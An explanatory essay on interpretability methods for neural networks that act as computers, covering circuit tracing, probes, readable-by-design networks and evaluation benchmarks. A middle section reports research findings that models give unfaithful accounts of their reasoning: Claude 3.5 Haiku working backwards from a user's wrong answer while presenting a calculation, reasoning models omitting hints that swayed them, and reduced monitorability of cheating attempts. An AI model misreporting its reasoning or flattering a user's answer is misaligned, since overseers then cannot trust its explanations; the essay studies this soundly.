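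The explanation accounted less well for the model's mistakes. Problems that the model got wrong matched slightly more heuristics than those it got right, but the matching units favoured the correct answer slightly less strongly on average. Engineers can prove an adder circuit correct column by column, but they can't prove a collection of overlapping heuristics correct this way, so reading the heuristics doesn't tell them which sums will fail.

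*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Units in a large model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then followed how the active features influence each other on a particular prompt, and tested the result by changing some of those features in the original model.

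The model adds along two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works like a table of last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, or another number with the right last digit will be closer.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had presumably learned this description from human explanations, while its own method came from training to predict answers. So a model's account of its method is not good evidence of the method it uses.

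Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next, but a neural computer's users would want to know how it handles every file.

### Reading the current state

Users may care less about the algorithm than about facts about what the machine currently stores, such as whether a saved file still exists. Researchers can check for such a fact with a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from the network's activations. They train the probe on examples for which they already know the fact.

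The best-known example is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves without ever being given the board or the rules. Using probes on its activations, the researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 2%. When they altered the activations so that the probes showed a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

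This intervention matters because a probe alone shows only that the information is present. A network might carry a fact without using it, and a powerful probe might itself compute the fact from the list of moves. Simpler probes reduce the second risk but can miss information stored in an unexpected form. In the Othello network, a simple probe for black and white pieces did poorly, but a later one for "mine" and "the opponent's" worked well. Because the players alternate, a black piece is "mine" on one move and "the opponent's" on the next.

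Even when a network's state can be read, its algorithm may not be simple. According to Nikankin and colleagues, later research found that the Othello network predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics. An engineer could therefore read the board from the network's state and still be unable to guarantee that the network will update the board correctly after an unusual move.

Probes can also show when information appears. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B and could read the answer to an arithmetic problem reliably only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, which helped them locate the layers that produce the answer. But each of their probes chose among 1,000 possible answers, and a document has far more possible contents than a probe could list. Reading an exact document from a state would require a decoder that reconstructs it piece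 by piece, and one wrong character could matter.

### Written reasoning as an execution trace

A neural computer that writes down its steps may still need probes. The text is easier to read than activations, but how much it reveals depends on whether the computer uses it. The interpreter that Percepta compiled into a transformer reads its earlier trace to find the numbers it needs, so changing the stack in the trace from 3 and 5 to 3 and 6 before an addition changes the result from 8 to 9.

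A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer in the same way, but the model also computes internally between tokens, and the text may not mention that work. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. Tracing its computation showed that it had found 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

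In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this kind of omission occurs. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models could often answer these questions without much written reasoning. On tasks that a model can't do without writing out steps, it has to do more of the computation in its written reasoning, which may then be more informative.

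Newer models are not necessarily easier to read. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to cheat on a task, from what the model writes and does.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written trace by editing the trace, as in the stack example. If they change an intermediate value and the final answer stays the same, the model probably got the answer some other way. If the answer changes, the model uses the value, but it may also rely on something it hasn't written down.

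### Networks designed to be read

Another approach is to restrict a network from the start so that people can follow its computation. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (Silva, 2026) describes a network that works with registers, the small storage locations that a processor's instructions read and write. Each register holds a list of numbers between 0 and 1. An instruction specifies an operation, two registers to read and one to write. A trained component, the router, selects one of eight operations, and fixed code calculates the result and stores it.

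Every step leaves a record of the selected operation, the registers involved and the new values. A conventional program can replay the same instructions and find the first step where its results differ from the record. Silva points out that existing work on neural computers provides no such audit trail.

Silva trained the main version on 3,000 programs of 10 to 60 instructions and tested it on programs of up to 1,000. Without rounding, its results matched the reference program exactly. Another version rounded each stored value to one of 256 levels, as low-precision hardware might. After 1,000 instructions, its registers differed from the reference by 0.0025 on average, even though it had chosen the right operation at every step. When Silva rounded the reference's values the same way in separate tests, the two matched exactly. The replay can therefore distinguish harmless rounding from a wrong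 operation.

The perfect selection of operations is less impressive than it sounds, because the router receives the name of the right operation as an input. The arithmetic isn't learned either. Two of the eight operations, AND and MUL, are ordinary multiplication here, so it's impossible to tell from the stored values which one the network selected.

When Silva hid the operation and the network had to infer it, the average error on new tasks and lengths was between 0.24 and 0.36. For comparison, two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average. The readable record also depends on training the router to use the right names. Without that training signal, the router's selected operation matched the reference in only 74.5% of steps in programs of 200 instructions.

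*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a restricted transformer that software can convert into a Python program after training. Each attention head reads particular variables, compares them by a simple rule and writes the result to its own place, much as in the language RASP. Training chooses the variables and rules. The method worked well for sorting short lists and similar problems, and it could also handle simple language tasks such as finding names in text, but ordinary transformers did better as inputs became longer and vocabularies larger. The resulting programs can also be long, which can make them hard to understand as a whole even though each line is readable.

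*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build networks without any training. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, writes code that sets a network's weights, sees how many test examples the network gets right and revises the weights. Other models check that the agent has not trained the network and that the agent's changes make sense to a human reader.

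The method reached 100% accuracy on 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication and sorting, when tested on 2,000 new examples of each. The agent usually translated a known algorithm into weights. For example, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, the network repeatedly replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller of A and B.

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
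| Start | 48 | 18 |
| 1 | 30 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

The answer is 6, and further steps leave the pair unchanged. A block of three simple units carries out each step, and the network repeats the block 1,000 times. That is just enough for any pair of numbers up to 999, since 999 and 1 take exactly 1,000 steps. If someone adapted the network to accept longer numbers but kept the number of repeats, it would stop before finishing 2,000 and 1, having reached only 1,000 and 1. Anyone who understands the mechanism can predict this limit, which the test examples could not have revealed because they contained no numbers this large.

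Mehta and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions capture how the networks work. One agent described each network in at most 200 words, and another rebuilt it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100%, but this is weak evidence, since an agent can solve these tasks without a description. The size of the rebuilt networks is more informative, as they had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, while networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

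The results were weaker on language tasks, which have no known exact algorithm. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that counts positive words as negative after a word such as "not". At recognising paraphrases, the method did worse than always giving the most common answer. A neural computer would face the same difficulty, because networks are most useful for tasks that people have no program for, and the parts that do those tasks are harder to write in a readable form.

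### Testing the methods on known networks

An interpretation can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers test their methods on networks that Tracr compiled from known programs. If they conclude that one layer counts brackets and the next compares the counts, they can check this against the program.

But these networks are unusually tidy, with most of their weights at zero, so a method that works on them could still fail on an ordinary trained network. *InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta and colleagues, addresses this by training networks to follow a known program. During training, the software runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the one from another input, and adjusts the weights until the output changes as the program's output would if the matching variable were replaced in the same way. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and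 the researchers still know what each part does.

*MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for two kinds of problem. The best methods for finding which components and connections matter for a task either estimated each connection's effect on the output or learned which connections could be removed. The best method for finding where a network stores a particular variable used training examples labelled with that variable's value. Features from sparse autoencoders, which divide activations into many parts without such labels, did no better than the network's original units. This is a concern for neural computers because the best method needs labels, and nobody can supply them for a variable they don't know exists.

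A method can also find the right components without explaining them well enough to support a guarantee like those in the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues.

### Networks that generate screens

No published study appears to have traced the computation inside CLIGen, GUIWorld or NeuralOS. The closest work is *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which examines an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and draws their sum modulo a fixed number. In the simplest version, where each number always has the same picture, the model turns the pictures into periodic features and combines them using the same trigonometric identities as the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

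This suggests that working with pictures does not by itself make an algorithm unreadable. But the researchers analyzed only a single drawing step with fixed pictures in detail, and they already knew which algorithm to look for. A desktop model updates its state at every frame, uses many fonts and layouts, and learns from recordings that don't show the programs behind them.

NeuralOS would be a good first system to study because it often loses newly created folders and its state tracker is separate from its renderer. Researchers could train a probe to read from the tracker's state whether a folder exists. If the probe finds a folder that the screen doesn't show, the renderer is probably at fault. If it doesn't find the folder, the tracker has either lost it or stored it in a form the probe can't read.
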